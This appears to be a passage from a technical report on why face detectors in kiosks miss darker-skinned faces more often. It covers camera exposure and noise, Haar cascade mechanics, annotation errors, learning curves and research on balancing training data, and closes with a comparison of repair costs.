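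Stored photographs can't test a new camera, a different exposure setting or new instructions on the screen, because each of these changes the photographs. For such updates, the firm has to bring volunteers back. It can save time by starting with the conditions and groups that gave the worst results before, then repeating the full test if those results have changed. It should do the same when a customer wants to install the kiosk in conditions it hasn't tested, such as beside a large window when every run took place against a plain wall.

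## Finding the cause: camera, detector or training data

When a test shows a gap, the firm has to find out what is causing it before paying for a repair. More training photographs won't help much if the camera leaves dark faces almost black, and a brighter lamp won't help if the apparent misses come from badly drawn boxes in the test set.

### Light, exposure and noise

A camera sensor counts photons, the particles of light, and darker skin sends it fewer of them. By the formula that defines L*, skin with a lightness of 60 reflects about 28% of the light that falls on it. Skin with a lightness of 32 reflects about 7%, a quarter as much. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies from pixel to pixel even on evenly lit skin. This variation, called noise, is the square root of the average count:

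- lighter skin: 10,000 photons per pixel, noise of 100, signal-to-noise ratio of 100
- darker skin: 2,500 photons per pixel, noise of 50, signal-to-noise ratio of 50

A face that reflects a quarter as much light has half the signal-to-noise ratio. In good light this hardly matters, because both pictures are clean. In light a hundred times dimmer, the ratios fall to 10 for the lighter face and 5 for the darker one. The sensor's electronics also add noise that doesn't shrink with the light. If that noise is equivalent to 5 photons per pixel, the ratios become 8.9 and 3.5, so the darker face loses more. Software can recover some of this loss when it shrinks an image, because averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter.

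Automatic exposure can make the shortage of light worse. The simplest kind measures the average brightness of the whole scene and adjusts the exposure until that average is a medium grey. If a traveller stands in front of a bright window, the window raises the average and the camera shortens the exposure. If the camera cuts the exposure to a quarter, the sensor collects 2,500 photons per pixel from the lighter face, as many as it collected from the darker face before, and only 625 from the darker face. Many cameras set the exposure for the face instead, but they have to detect the face first. If the detector misses a face because the first frame is too dark, later frames may stay too dark.

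A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. The camera needs four times the exposure, for example 1/25 of a second instead of 1/100, to collect as many photons from the darker face as from the lighter one. If the traveller's head moves across the picture at 200 pixels per second, the blur grows from 2 pixels to 8. Amplifying the signal avoids the blur but amplifies the noise too. When Dooley and colleagues artificially damaged photographs, noise was the most disruptive type of damage for five of the six face detectors on one dataset, and zoom blur was the most disruptive for all six on two others. A brighter lamp avoids the trade-off between noise and blur.

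### Face brightness and recognition errors

Researchers have measured the effects of exposure on different groups mainly in face recognition, not detection. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured skin brightness in 127,319 mugshots taken under consistent indoor lighting. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the average was 139 for African American men and 188 for white men. The most underexposed photographs were mostly of African Americans, and the most overexposed mostly of white people.

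Overexposure and underexposure both made the recognition software mistake one person for another more often. With the program ArcFace, the false match rate for white men rose from 0.0096% in photographs of medium brightness to 0.0255% in strongly overexposed photographs. For African American men, it rose from 0.0374% to 0.0462% in strongly underexposed photographs. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the lighting for each person.

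Correcting the lighting would not have removed the gap between the groups, though. Even at medium brightness, ArcFace's false match rate was nearly four times as high for African American men as for white men. On the same photographs, a commercial program's rate was about a third as high for African American men as for white men. The medium band was broad enough to leave some differences in brightness, but these were the same for both programs, so which group did worse depended on the software.

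Overexposure can also put lighter-skinned people at a disadvantage. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of mugshots of the same woman and found lower similarity scores for white women than for African American women. In about 2,200 of the white women's photographs, large parts of the skin were almost pure white. When the researchers kept only the 1,000 pairs per group whose two photographs were closest in brightness, the distance between the groups' scores shrank by 47%. Because they selected photographs rather than changing the lighting, the two photographs in each remaining pair may also have been alike in other ways, such as the date or the camera. Still, a firm that installs a brighter lamp to help its detector find darker-skinned faces should retest the detector on lighter-skinned people.

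### How a Haar cascade rejects a face

Cook and colleagues think that the Haar cascade's higher miss rate on darker skin in the kiosk study probably had to do with how skin lightness interacts with the camera's optics. But a neural network found every face in the same photographs, so the cascade's own method must matter as well. Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, describe how the original version works on a greyscale image:

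1. The software moves a square window across the image, at many positions and sizes.
2. Inside the window, it adds up the brightness in neighbouring rectangles and subtracts one total from another. One such comparison checks whether the eyes are darker than the upper cheeks, and another whether they are darker than the bridge of the nose.
3. Each comparison that meets its threshold adds a weighted vote for "face".
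4. If the votes in a stage are too few, the software discards the window immediately. Otherwise it moves on to the next stage.
5. A window that passes all 38 stages counts as a face.

The first stage makes only two comparisons, yet it discards about half of the windows that contain no face. On average, the software makes 8 of its 6,060 comparisons per window, which made it about 15 times as fast as earlier detectors. The drawback is that a face rejected at one stage can't make up for it at a later one, so small differences between groups accumulate. Suppose that each stage passes 99.9% of lighter faces and 99.5% of darker ones:

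- lighter faces: 0.999³⁸ = 96.3% found, a miss rate of 3.7%
- darker faces: 0.995³⁸ = 82.7% found, a miss rate of 17.3%

The software corrects for lighting by dividing differences in brightness by the standard deviation of the whole window. A picture that is three times darker all over therefore gives the same result, so low contrast alone does not cause a rejection. The correction fails when the window also contains a bright background, because the background raises the standard deviation. In this example, a background with a brightness of 220 fills a fifth of the window.

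| | Lighter face | Darker face |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness of the face | 150 | 50 |
| Standard deviation within the face | 30 | 10 |
| Difference between cheeks and eyes | 60 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the whole window | 39 | 69 |
| Corrected difference | 1.5 | 0.3 |

If the threshold is 0.5, the lighter face passes this comparison and the darker one fails. With a background a third as bright, the darker face would also score 1.5. Viola and Jones noticed such failures when faces were very dark and the background was light. A correction that ignored extreme brightness values improved detection but required much more computing. They also found that the detector usually fails when something covers the eyes, which may be why glasses made misses more likely in the kiosk study.

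The cascade's thresholds come from training photographs, so a lack of dark faces among them could also contribute. Viola and Jones used 4,916 faces from the web and did not report their skin tones. Many developers do not choose the photographs, because the OpenCV library supplies ready-made cascades, as Huamán explains in its tutorial.

### What a neural detector does differently

A neural detector learns from examples too, but it isn't limited to comparing rectangles. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine which patterns each layer responds to. Early layers usually respond to edges and later ones to larger shapes, such as an eye or the outline of a head. When the eyes are faint, the network can still use the mouth, the hairline and the outline. But if the training photographs include few dark faces in dim light, the network may detect such faces poorly.

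Some neural detectors also reject candidates early. MTCNN runs three small networks in sequence, and a face that one of them discards never reaches the next. RetinaFace finds faces in a single pass. This difference may be why MTCNN scored lower on the darkest skin in the FHIBE benchmark while RetinaFace did not, though nobody tested that explanation there. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, used versions of both detectors trained on the same dataset, WIDER FACE. If the FHIBE versions were trained on it too, a shortage of dark faces in the training data can't fully explain MTCNN's lower score, because RetinaFace had the same shortage.

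### Skin tone and the features that accompany it

Darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people in a test set may also differ in hair, make-up and face shape. Two studies of gender *classification* tried to separate skin tone from these features. For *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues collected portraits like those in *Gender Shades* and changed only the brightness of the skin. IBM's classifier correctly classified 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and 98.5% of the lighter-skinned women. Lightening the skin of the 212 darker-skinned women led to only five or nine more correct classifications, depending on the method. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women caused at most two new errors.

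Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin tone alone has a minimal effect. "Minor" might be more accurate, since nine corrections would be about a quarter of the classifier's roughly 37 errors on darker-skinned women. But skin tone does not account for most of the gap.

Hair length seemed a better explanation, but it did not account for the whole gap. Of 33 misclassified darker-skinned women, 29 had short hair, but among short-haired women, accuracy was still 75% for darker skin and 90% for lighter skin. When the researchers used other classifiers on portraits cropped to exclude the hair, a gap of around 15 points remained. They suspect it comes from differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, including make-up.

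In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues used computer-generated faces. They made 1,000 sets of eight, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance, and kept other features as constant as they could. Human raters then labelled the faces. The two classifiers the researchers had trained did worst on darker-skinned women when tested on real politicians, but skin colour had a negligible effect on the matched faces, where hair length, age, make-up and facial hair mattered. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the classifiers needed more training photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, rather than simply more of darker-skinned women.

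The two studies' findings match on skin colour but seem to conflict on hair. This may be partly because the matched faces all had nearly the same shape. If facial shape caused some of the gap, as Muthukumar and colleagues suspect, the matched faces would have removed that cause from the test. The image generator was also trained mostly on white faces, and it tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned man look female. The earrings could have made darker-skinned women easier to classify and so hidden an effect of skin colour.

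Neither result applies directly to detection. Lightening a finished portrait tests how software responds to brightness, but it can't restore detail that a camera failed to record in a dim hall. The method could still help in testing detectors. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended it to recognition, with 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces. Large, centred faces are too easy to find, so a firm testing a detector would have to place matched faces in realistic scenes. It would also have to simulate its camera's exposure and noise.

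### Faults in the test

Sometimes the gap comes from the annotations. Mittal and colleagues tested four face detectors on 288 faces, and all four appeared to miss more men than women. On inspection, DSFD and RetinaFace had found faces that the test counted as missed. The annotators had drawn loose boxes and the detectors had drawn tight ones, so the two overlapped too little. Small faces suffer most from this. If an annotator leaves a margin of 5 pixels around the detector's box:

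- 20-pixel face: 20² / 30² = 0.44, a miss if the test requires 0.5
- 200-pixel face: 200² / 210² = 0.91, a pass

The example Mittal and colleagues show contains small faces of men, so loose bounding boxes probably explain some of the apparent gap between men and women.

Annotators may also overlook faces. Suppose a test set contains 100 darker-skinned faces, the annotators miss the 10 hardest to see, and the detector misses those 10 and two others. The detector's true miss rate is 12%, but the tester reports 2 misses among 90 faces, or 2.2%. If a better detector found the 10 overlooked faces, they would be scored as false detections. Someone should therefore look at every apparent false detection before counting it.

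Overexposed photographs can also put darker-skinned people in the lighter group. This happened when Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) used software to rate the skin type in 150 mugshots of one African American person. Most ratings fell in types I to III, but after the researchers corrected the colours, most fell between III and V.

One group's photographs may also be harder. Suppose a detector misses 2% of faces seen from the front and 20% of faces in profile, whatever their skin tone. If profiles make up 10% of the lighter-skinned group and 40% of the darker-skinned group, the miss rates are 3.8% and 9.2%. The gap of 5.4 points disappears when the tester compares only front views. This is a realistic worry, since MTCNN found 66% of front-facing faces and 36% of profiles in the test by Mittal and colleagues.

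A small test set can also make training data appear to be the cause of a gap in accuracy. When Mittal and colleagues gave MTCNN extra training on photographs balanced by skin tone, the standard deviation of its accuracy across skin tones fell from 8.4 points to 5.6. But the test set had only 288 faces, or about 48 for each of six skin tones. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points at MTCNN's original accuracy of 64%, and 4 to 5 points at the 86% it reached after training on the full set. Some of the rise in accuracy may also have come from MTCNN learning to draw boxes as loosely as the annotators did.

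### Isolating the cause

The firm can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time and measuring the gap after each change. The table lists the cheapest checks first.

| Hold fixed | Change | If the gap closes | If the gap remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, detector | Recheck the boxes, the misses and the false detections by hand | The annotations were at fault | The misses are real |
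| Detector, threshold | Compare only faces of similar size, angle and lighting | One group had harder photographs | Skin tone, or something that accompanies it, matters |
| Photographs | Use another detector, with a similar number of false detections | The first detector's design or training is at fault | Suspect the photographs, or a weakness that both detectors share |
| Photographs, detector | Brighten the faces in software | The detector handles dark images badly | The camera lost the detail, or brightness isn't the cause |
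| People, camera, detector | Add light to the face, or set the exposure for it | Lighting or exposure is at fault | Suspect the detector or its training data |
| People, lighting, detector | Use another camera | The first camera is at fault | Suspect the lighting, the detector or its training data |
| Detector design, test photographs | Add darker-skinned faces to the training data | The training data had too few of them | The design or the photographs set the limit, or the detector needs more data |

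A test of the training data needs a control. If the firm adds 5,000 darker-skinned faces and the gap shrinks, the detector may have benefited just from having more photographs. The firm should train a second copy with 5,000 extra lighter-skinned faces instead and compare the two. For the lighting tests, it should include both volunteers the detector missed and volunteers it found, and photograph each one under both lighting conditions.

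More than one change may close the gap. Suppose a kiosk misses 10% of darker-skinned people and 1% of lighter-skinned people. A new lamp alone lowers the miss rate for darker-skinned people to 2%, a new detector alone does the same, and the two together lower it to 1%. Most of the extra misses occur only when the old detector is used in poor light, so the firm could reasonably call either one the cause. If a remaining gap of one percentage point is acceptable, the firm can choose the cheaper repair.

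## How much more training data equal accuracy needs

Adding darker-skinned faces to the training data can close the accuracy gap, narrow it or make no difference. The reason the detector misses darker-skinned faces determines how many more a firm needs, and whether any number will be enough.

### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's error into variance, bias and noise. To apply the paper's definitions to a face detector, suppose a firm trains ten copies, each on a different random sample of 10,000 photographs, and runs all ten on the same test faces.

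If seven copies of the detector find a face and three miss it, the misses depend on which photographs those three happened to be trained on, and the error is called variance. If most copies miss a face that the best possible detector would find from the same pixels, the error is called bias, and it usually means that the design is too limited. Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible detector, because the image doesn't contain enough information. Noise in this sense includes more than graininess, since a camera that records a face as solid black also causes it.

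For each group, the three parts add up:

error = noise + bias + variance

More training data mainly reduces variance, because large samples resemble each other more than small ones do. It can't reduce noise or make a rigid design flexible. Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal error on both unless it receives extra information or adds avoidable error. For a face detector, the extra information could come from a better camera, while adding avoidable error would mean making the detector less accurate for the group it detects well.

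In one test, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, but they estimated from fitted curves that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Ding, Hardt and colleagues later built much larger census datasets for *Retiring Adult* (2021) and found that more data did not necessarily reduce gaps between groups. They contrast this with tasks such as vision, where more representative data can help.

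A firm can measure variance by retraining its detector on different samples of training data. Bias and noise are harder to tell apart, because nobody has the best possible detector to compare with. But if a detector with a different design finds the faces the first one missed in the same photographs, with no more false detections, noise can't explain the misses.

### A group's learning curve

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's error falls as the training set grows:

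error = σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from everybody.

The first term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. Its size for a given number of examples depends on σ², and p determines how quickly it falls as examples are added. Quadrupling the number of examples halves this error if p is 0.5, but removes only about a third of it if p is 0.3.

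The second term falls as examples from any group are added. A detector can learn from any group's faces that two eyes usually sit above a mouth, so a group with few photographs still benefits from everyone else's. The last term, δ, is the error floor, which consists of the noise and whatever bias the design retains with unlimited data.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, none of them about faces. On a set of animals and vehicles, p was about 0.5 for both groups, and the total amount of data had almost no separate effect. On photographs of skin lesions, p was 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over and 0.13 for younger ones. Results for the younger patients also improved with the total amount of data, while those for the older patients hardly did. A firm therefore can't use values fitted to another task, or assume that two groups in its own task share the same values.

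Extra data can also lower accuracy, a possibility the formula excludes. When Rolf and colleagues removed one study's 7,401 images from a training set of 16,965, accuracy on the other studies' images rose from 0.890 to 0.905 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The removed images contained only benign lesions, which made them misleading training data for the rest.

### Three explanations for the same gap

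Suppose a detector misses 2% of lighter-skinned faces and 4% of darker-skinned ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the benefit of other groups' data and let p be 0.5. The training set contains 40,000 lighter-skinned faces, with a σ² of 4 and no floor, so their miss rate is 4 / √40,000 = 2%. Each of the following situations would produce the 4% miss rate for darker-skinned faces.

| Explanation | Darker-skinned faces in training | σ² | Floor | Darker-skinned faces needed to reach 2% |
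|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few faces | 10,000 | 4 | 0% | 40,000 |
| Each face reduces the error by less | 40,000 | 8 | 0% | 160,000 |
| Higher floor | 40,000 | 4 | 2% | No number is enough |

If accuracy is lower on darker skin only because the training set has too few darker-skinned faces, the detector needs the same number of faces from each group, 40,000. The firm has to collect another 30,000 darker-skinned faces only because it collected too few at the start.

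If σ² is larger, darker skin does need more data. Equal numbers of faces give unequal accuracy, and a larger number for the worse-served group can make the accuracy equal. This could happen because the group's photographs vary more, in lighting for example, so that a sample of any given size covers them less well. The required number is (σ² / target error)^(1/p), so doubling σ² multiplies it by 2^(1/p):

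- p = 0.5: 2² = 4 times as many faces
- p = 0.3: 2^3.33 = about 10 times as many
- p = 0.2: 2⁵ = 32 times as many

If a firm knows only that its detector has twice the error rate on darker skin when trained on equal amounts of data from each group, it can't tell whether equal accuracy would take four times as much data on darker skin or 32 times as much.

If the floor is at or above the target, no amount of similar data is enough. A floor below the target is less serious, but it is easily mistaken for a higher σ². With a floor of 1% and a σ² of 4, the firm would need 160,000 darker-skinned faces to reach 2%, the same number as with a σ² of 8 and no floor. If it then kept adding data for both groups, the gap would settle at 1 percentage point, whereas with no floor it would close.

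### Leaving one ethnic group out of training

The experiments on WIDER-FAIR come closest to testing these explanations on a face detector. Moussi and colleagues used the dataset's 16,256 images to train YOLOv5, a fast neural network that finds all the faces in an image in one pass. They then trained it again with one ethnic group left out. The reduced training sets were all the same size, and the test photographs, which were about equally difficult for each group, stayed the same. The table shows average recall over three training runs.

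| Group left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.895 |
| Black | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| Indian | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.894 |

Leaving Asian or Indian faces out of the training set did not make the detector worse at finding them. It found 92% of Asian faces without having trained on any, slightly more than when it had, so it evidently learned enough from other groups' faces. Leaving out Black faces, however, raised the miss rate on them by 2 to 3 percentage points. Recall on Black faces was 0.835 when the training set contained none and 0.857 to 0.865 when it lacked another group instead.

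Even with Black faces in the training data, the detector's recall on them was 3 to 6 points lower than on other groups. If the training sets had roughly the same mix as the full dataset, the small share of Black faces can't be the whole explanation. Black people make up about 10% of the dataset, but Asian people also make up about 10% and Indian people about 9%, and the detector found both more often than it found White people, who make up 71%. The detector may need more examples of Black faces than of others, or it may still miss more of them however many it trains on. The experiment measured recall on Black faces only with none in training and with about a tenth, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Training sets that were 20% and 40% Black would have helped.

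The differences are also small enough that they need to be replicated. If a fifth of the dataset went into the test set, it would contain about 330 Black faces, and the drop in recall from 0.857 to 0.835 would be about seven faces. The 95% confidence interval for a recall of 0.86 would run from about 0.82 to 0.90. The comparison between training sets is somewhat more reliable than that interval suggests, because every detector was tested on the same faces.

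Moussi and colleagues warn that their single annotator may have made mistakes. Wrong labels would hide part of the gap. They would also leave some Black faces in the training set that was supposed to have none, which would make the drop look too small. The dataset also excludes photographs with extremely blurred or hidden faces, and any with a face covering less than 0.15% of the image, so a gap that appears only in such photographs would not show up.

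The same experiment with men and women shows that a gap can shrink because the detector gets worse for one group. With both sexes in the training data, recall was 0.760 for women and 0.730 for men. Leaving women out narrowed the gap from 3 points to 1.4, but only because recall for women dropped to 0.745. Leaving men out lowered recall to 0.711 for men and raised it to 0.788 for women. These figures can't be compared with those for ethnic groups. Recall was above 0.83 for every ethnic group but below 0.79 for both sexes, so the test photographs or the quality of the detectors must have differed.

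Leaving a group out of the training data does far more damage in face recognition than in face detection. *Frequency Matters* (2025) reports that accuracy at deciding whether two photographs showed the same African person fell from 92.92% to 80.25% when the training data contained no African faces; guessing would score 50%. Detection probably depends more than recognition on features that all groups share, so estimates of how much data recognition needs are a poor guide for detectors.

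### Gaps that remain with equal data

Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained a neural network to sort face photographs into nine age bands. The photographs came from FairFace, a dataset labelled for perceived race and age, and each racial group had the same number of photographs and the same mix of ages. The network still did worst on faces labelled Black.

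They then trained a separate network on each group alone. In all but one comparison, the gap between Black faces and another group was wider when one network was trained on all groups than when each group had its own. Bell and Sagun attribute this to neural networks' tendency to fit simple patterns first, which can improve results on an easier group at the expense of another. In related experiments on photographs of animals and objects, the effect depended on the network's design. One network widened gaps by about 19%, while another narrowed them by 16% but was less accurate overall. The widening was greatest early in training, so a developer who stops training early to save time may make a gap worse.

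To test whether more data would help, Bell and Sagun put back the photographs of Black people that they had removed to make the groups equal. That group then had about 1.6 times as many photographs as any other, and the gap between it and each other group shrank. Showing the network the existing photographs of Black people twice as often also helped, but less. Part of the gap therefore came from a greater need for data rather than from an error floor. Under the learning curve, 1.6 times the data would remove about a fifth of the error that depends on a group's own examples if p is 0.5, and about an eighth if p is 0.3. It isn't surprising, then, that some of the gap remained.

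This is the best evidence here that a group can need more than an equal share of the training data, but it comes from age classification. Judging age depends on fine detail in the skin, which face detection can mostly do without. The age labels are also annotators' guesses. If those guesses were less accurate for Black faces, the network's measured error on those faces could not fall below a certain level, however many photographs were added.

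For other groups, extra data doesn't improve accuracy at all. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and trained them further on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether they made up all or none of the new data. A skin lesion model, however, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the new data included none of them. Neither a group's share of the original training data nor the model's earlier accuracy on that group reliably predicted whether the group would benefit.

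The difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups did help to predict it. If a network already turns darker and lighter faces into similar patterns of numbers, what it learns from one group will mostly carry over to the other. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for when a developer retrains only the last layer. Many firms start from a ready-made detector, so they could compare its internal representations of the two groups' faces before paying for photographs. Experiments on X-rays, skin lesions, handwritten digits and online comments support the method, but the study did not include face detection.

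### Whether equal numbers are the best mix

Many developers try to remove an accuracy gap between groups by training on the same number of photographs from each. In face recognition, where researchers have tested this approach most, it usually narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

In *Meta Balanced Network for Fair Face Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and Deng (2022) trained one network on a common dataset in which 85% of the photographs show lighter-skinned people, and another on a balanced dataset. The table shows how often each network correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person.

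| Training data | Tone I (lightest) | Tone II | Tone III | Tone IV (darkest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly lighter-skinned | 92.15% | 83.98% | 88.00% | 84.93% |
| Balanced | 93.92% | 90.60% | 92.98% | 90.98% |

The accuracy gap between the lightest and darkest groups fell from 7.2 points to 2.9. Accuracy also rose for the lightest group, although its share of the data had fallen sharply. Some of the improvement may come from the balanced dataset's larger size. It had about 590,000 photographs of 14,000 people, while the other dataset had 500,000 photographs of 10,000 people.

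Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may exist because dark-skinned faces are inherently difficult to recognize, which would mean a higher floor on their error rate. Their own results make this doubtful, because after balancing, the network did slightly worse on Tone II, the second-lightest group, than on the darkest. The four groups also come from a test set, Racial Faces in the Wild, that other researchers divide into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, so the differences may reflect facial features or the choice of photographs more than skin tone.

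*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) used that test set to compare 89 mixes of training data, each with 18 photographs of each of 5,000 people. It measured bias by the variance of the four groups' accuracies, or how widely they spread around their average. The variance was 13.53 when the groups had equal shares of the training data and 8.24 when 30% of the faces were African. Average accuracy was 74.8% in both cases.

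This shows that equal shares weren't the best mix for this network, but it is weak evidence for 30% in particular. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on African faces and fell by 1.4 on Caucasian faces, so about half of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces. The variance also changed erratically from one mix to the next. It was 12.16 in one mix with 28% African faces and 6.86 in another with 25% African and 35% Indian faces. When researchers try 89 mixes, some will look good by chance. The evidence is better for a mix with 40% African faces, because accuracy on African faces rose by nearly 3 points over the balanced mix and no other group lost more than 0.4.

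The usefulness of the photographs also differed by group. In the same study, a network trained only on Asian faces scored 71.8% on Asian faces, while one trained only on African faces scored 75.0% on the same Asian faces. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, examined the source of these photographs and found that the African ones had the highest average quality scores and the Asian ones the lowest. So σ² may depend on photograph quality, and a firm that collected better photographs of the worse-served group might need fewer.

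Kolla and Savadamuthu also show that the number of photographs of a group can matter more than the group's share of the training set. They compared a balanced set of 1.25 million photographs with an unbalanced set of about 5 million, of which 76.3% showed Caucasian faces and 14.5% showed African faces.

| Training data | Error on African faces | Error on Caucasian faces | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
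| Balanced, 1.25 million | 5.15% | 3.03% | 2.1 points | 1.7 |
| Unbalanced, 5 million | 3.25% | 0.98% | 2.3 points | 3.3 |

The larger set was better for both groups. African faces made up a smaller share of it, but it contained about 725,000 of them, compared with roughly 300,000 in the balanced set. It had only about 130,000 Indian faces, fewer than half as many as the balanced set, yet accuracy on Indian faces rose from 95.5% to 97.3%. Photographs of other groups probably compensated for the smaller number, as the second term of the learning curve would predict. A firm that discarded 3.75 million photographs to balance its dataset would have improved the ratio but made the product worse for everyone.

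More recent work has found the same conflict between balance and accuracy. With the racially balanced set of computer-generated faces in *SynthFaces* (2026), the average ratio between racial groups' recognition errors was 1.10, compared with 1.53 for a rival synthetic set, but overall accuracy was lower. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), balanced data narrowed gaps in labelling gender but slightly reduced accuracy. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that equal numbers of people in each ethnic group are not enough to balance a dataset, because people within a group differ in how closely they match the category.

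It makes sense for a firm training a face detector to keep all its useful photographs and add more of the group with the higher miss rate, for as long as this lowers that group's miss rate without raising another's. Equal numbers from each group are a reasonable starting point, but the firm has no reason to discard good data to reach them, or to stop adding photographs once it has.

### Estimating the curve from a pilot sample

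A firm can estimate its own learning curve before it pays for a large collection:

1. Choose the test subjects, the detector design and an acceptable number of false detections per photograph, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Train the detector with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 darker-skinned faces, leaving the rest of the training data unchanged. Repeat each size several times with different random samples.
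3. For each size, adjust the detection threshold to give the chosen number of false detections, then measure the miss rate on darker-skinned test subjects.
4. Fit a curve to the miss rates and read off the number of faces at which it reaches the target.

The repeats also show the variance between detectors trained on different samples of 8,000 faces. More data should help if these detectors miss different people, but it probably won't help much if they all miss the same people.

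Reading the number off the curve is the unreliable step, because the error floor barely affects the results until the training set is large. The table shows two invented curves, one with no floor and a p of 0.32, and the other with a floor of 3% and a p of 0.5.

| Darker-skinned faces in training | Miss rate, no floor | Miss rate, 3% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 2,000 | 9.6% | 9.4% |
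| 4,000 | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 8,000 | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 32,000 | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| 275,000 | 2.0% | 3.5% |

Up to 8,000 faces, where the pilot stops, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.3 points. The firm could not tell them apart, because a test on 1,000 people measures a 9% miss rate only to within about 1.8 points either way. But if the first curve is right, the firm would need about 275,000 faces to reach a 2% miss rate, and if the second is right, it could never reach that rate.

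Even a curve of the right shape can give the wrong number of photographs, because learning curves flatten out. If p is 0.5, predicting a miss rate of 1.8% when the true rate is 2% makes the estimated number of faces wrong by about a quarter. If p is 0.3, the error is about 40%. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, where they used results from up to 600,000 photographs to estimate how many an image classifier would need to reach 67% accuracy. It needed 900,000. The four types of curve they used predicted the accuracy to within 1 to 6 percentage points, but the estimates of the number of photographs were wrong by 120,000 to 310,000.

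Small pilots give less reliable predictions. Rolf and colleagues drew ten random pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, and used each to calculate the best mix for a dataset of 40,000. The recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending only on which reviews were in the pilot. Alloula and colleagues found curves of this type so unstable that they used straight lines instead. Some learning curves don't have the expected shape, and *LCDB 1.1* (2025), which describes a database of learning curves, reports that this is more common than researchers had thought. The prediction also fails if the later photographs differ from the pilot's, for example because the firm took the first 8,000 in its own office and bought the rest from a supplier.

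Mahmood and colleagues recommend planning for up to five rounds of collection and refitting the curve after each. They also suggest fitting several types of curve, since some tend to underestimate the number of photographs needed and others to overestimate it, so together they give a rough range. For the firm in the example, the two curves would differ by 0.6 points after a round that brought the total to 32,000 faces. That difference would still be hard to detect with 1,000 test subjects, but the round would cost far less than buying 275,000 faces based on the pilot alone.

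The firm can also look for a floor directly by showing people the photographs in which every retrained copy of the detector missed the face. If these people can't see a face either, the firm should improve the camera or the lighting before it buys more photographs. If they can see it easily, the firm should try another detector before deciding how much more data to collect.

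## What each repair costs in data, computing and response time

A firm that knows why its detector misses darker-skinned faces can often narrow the gap without collecting new training data. The table lists the main repairs, roughly from least to most expensive. The order depends on the product, since a brighter lamp costs little for one kiosk but a lot for 10,000.

| Repair | Data | Computing and response time | Main side effect |
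|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an old detector with a newer ready-made one | Test photographs only | Often more computing per image | Different false detections |
| Improve the light or the exposure | Test photographs only | No delay, unless the camera has to take a second picture | Overexposed lighter faces |
| Lower the threshold | Test photographs only | More boxes to process | More false detections |
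| Reweight the training data | Group labels for existing photographs | One more training run, same speed in use | A wider gap for another group |
| Collect new photographs | Thousands of them | One more training run, same speed in use | Risks to the people photographed |
| Use a larger model | The existing photographs | Slower for every user | Higher hardware and energy costs |

### Replacing an old detector

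In the kiosk study by Cook and colleagues, replacing OpenCV's Haar cascade with a small neural network cut the miss rate from 8.36% to zero on the same photographs. Both detectors are free and run in OpenCV, so a developer could switch with little work. Neural networks need a lot of training data, which can raise copyright and privacy problems. A firm using a ready-made network doesn't have to collect that data, but it should still check where the data came from.

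John Howard, one of the kiosk researchers, advised developers not to use OpenCV in public-facing products that deal with faces, Biometric Update reported. Taken literally, that advice would also rule out the OpenCV neural network that missed nobody. The problem is the library's older detector. In their paper, the researchers recommend more narrowly that libraries retire such detectors when they can offer a better one that is just as easy to use.

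Haar cascades became popular because they were fast on slow computers. Viola and Jones reported processing about 15 images per second, each 384 by 288 pixels, on a 700 MHz processor. Neural detectors can need more computing, but small ones are now fast too. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019) reported that a lightweight version of their RetinaFace detector runs in real time on a single processor core at 640 by 480 pixels. The two measurements come from different hardware, so a firm should time both detectors on its own device.

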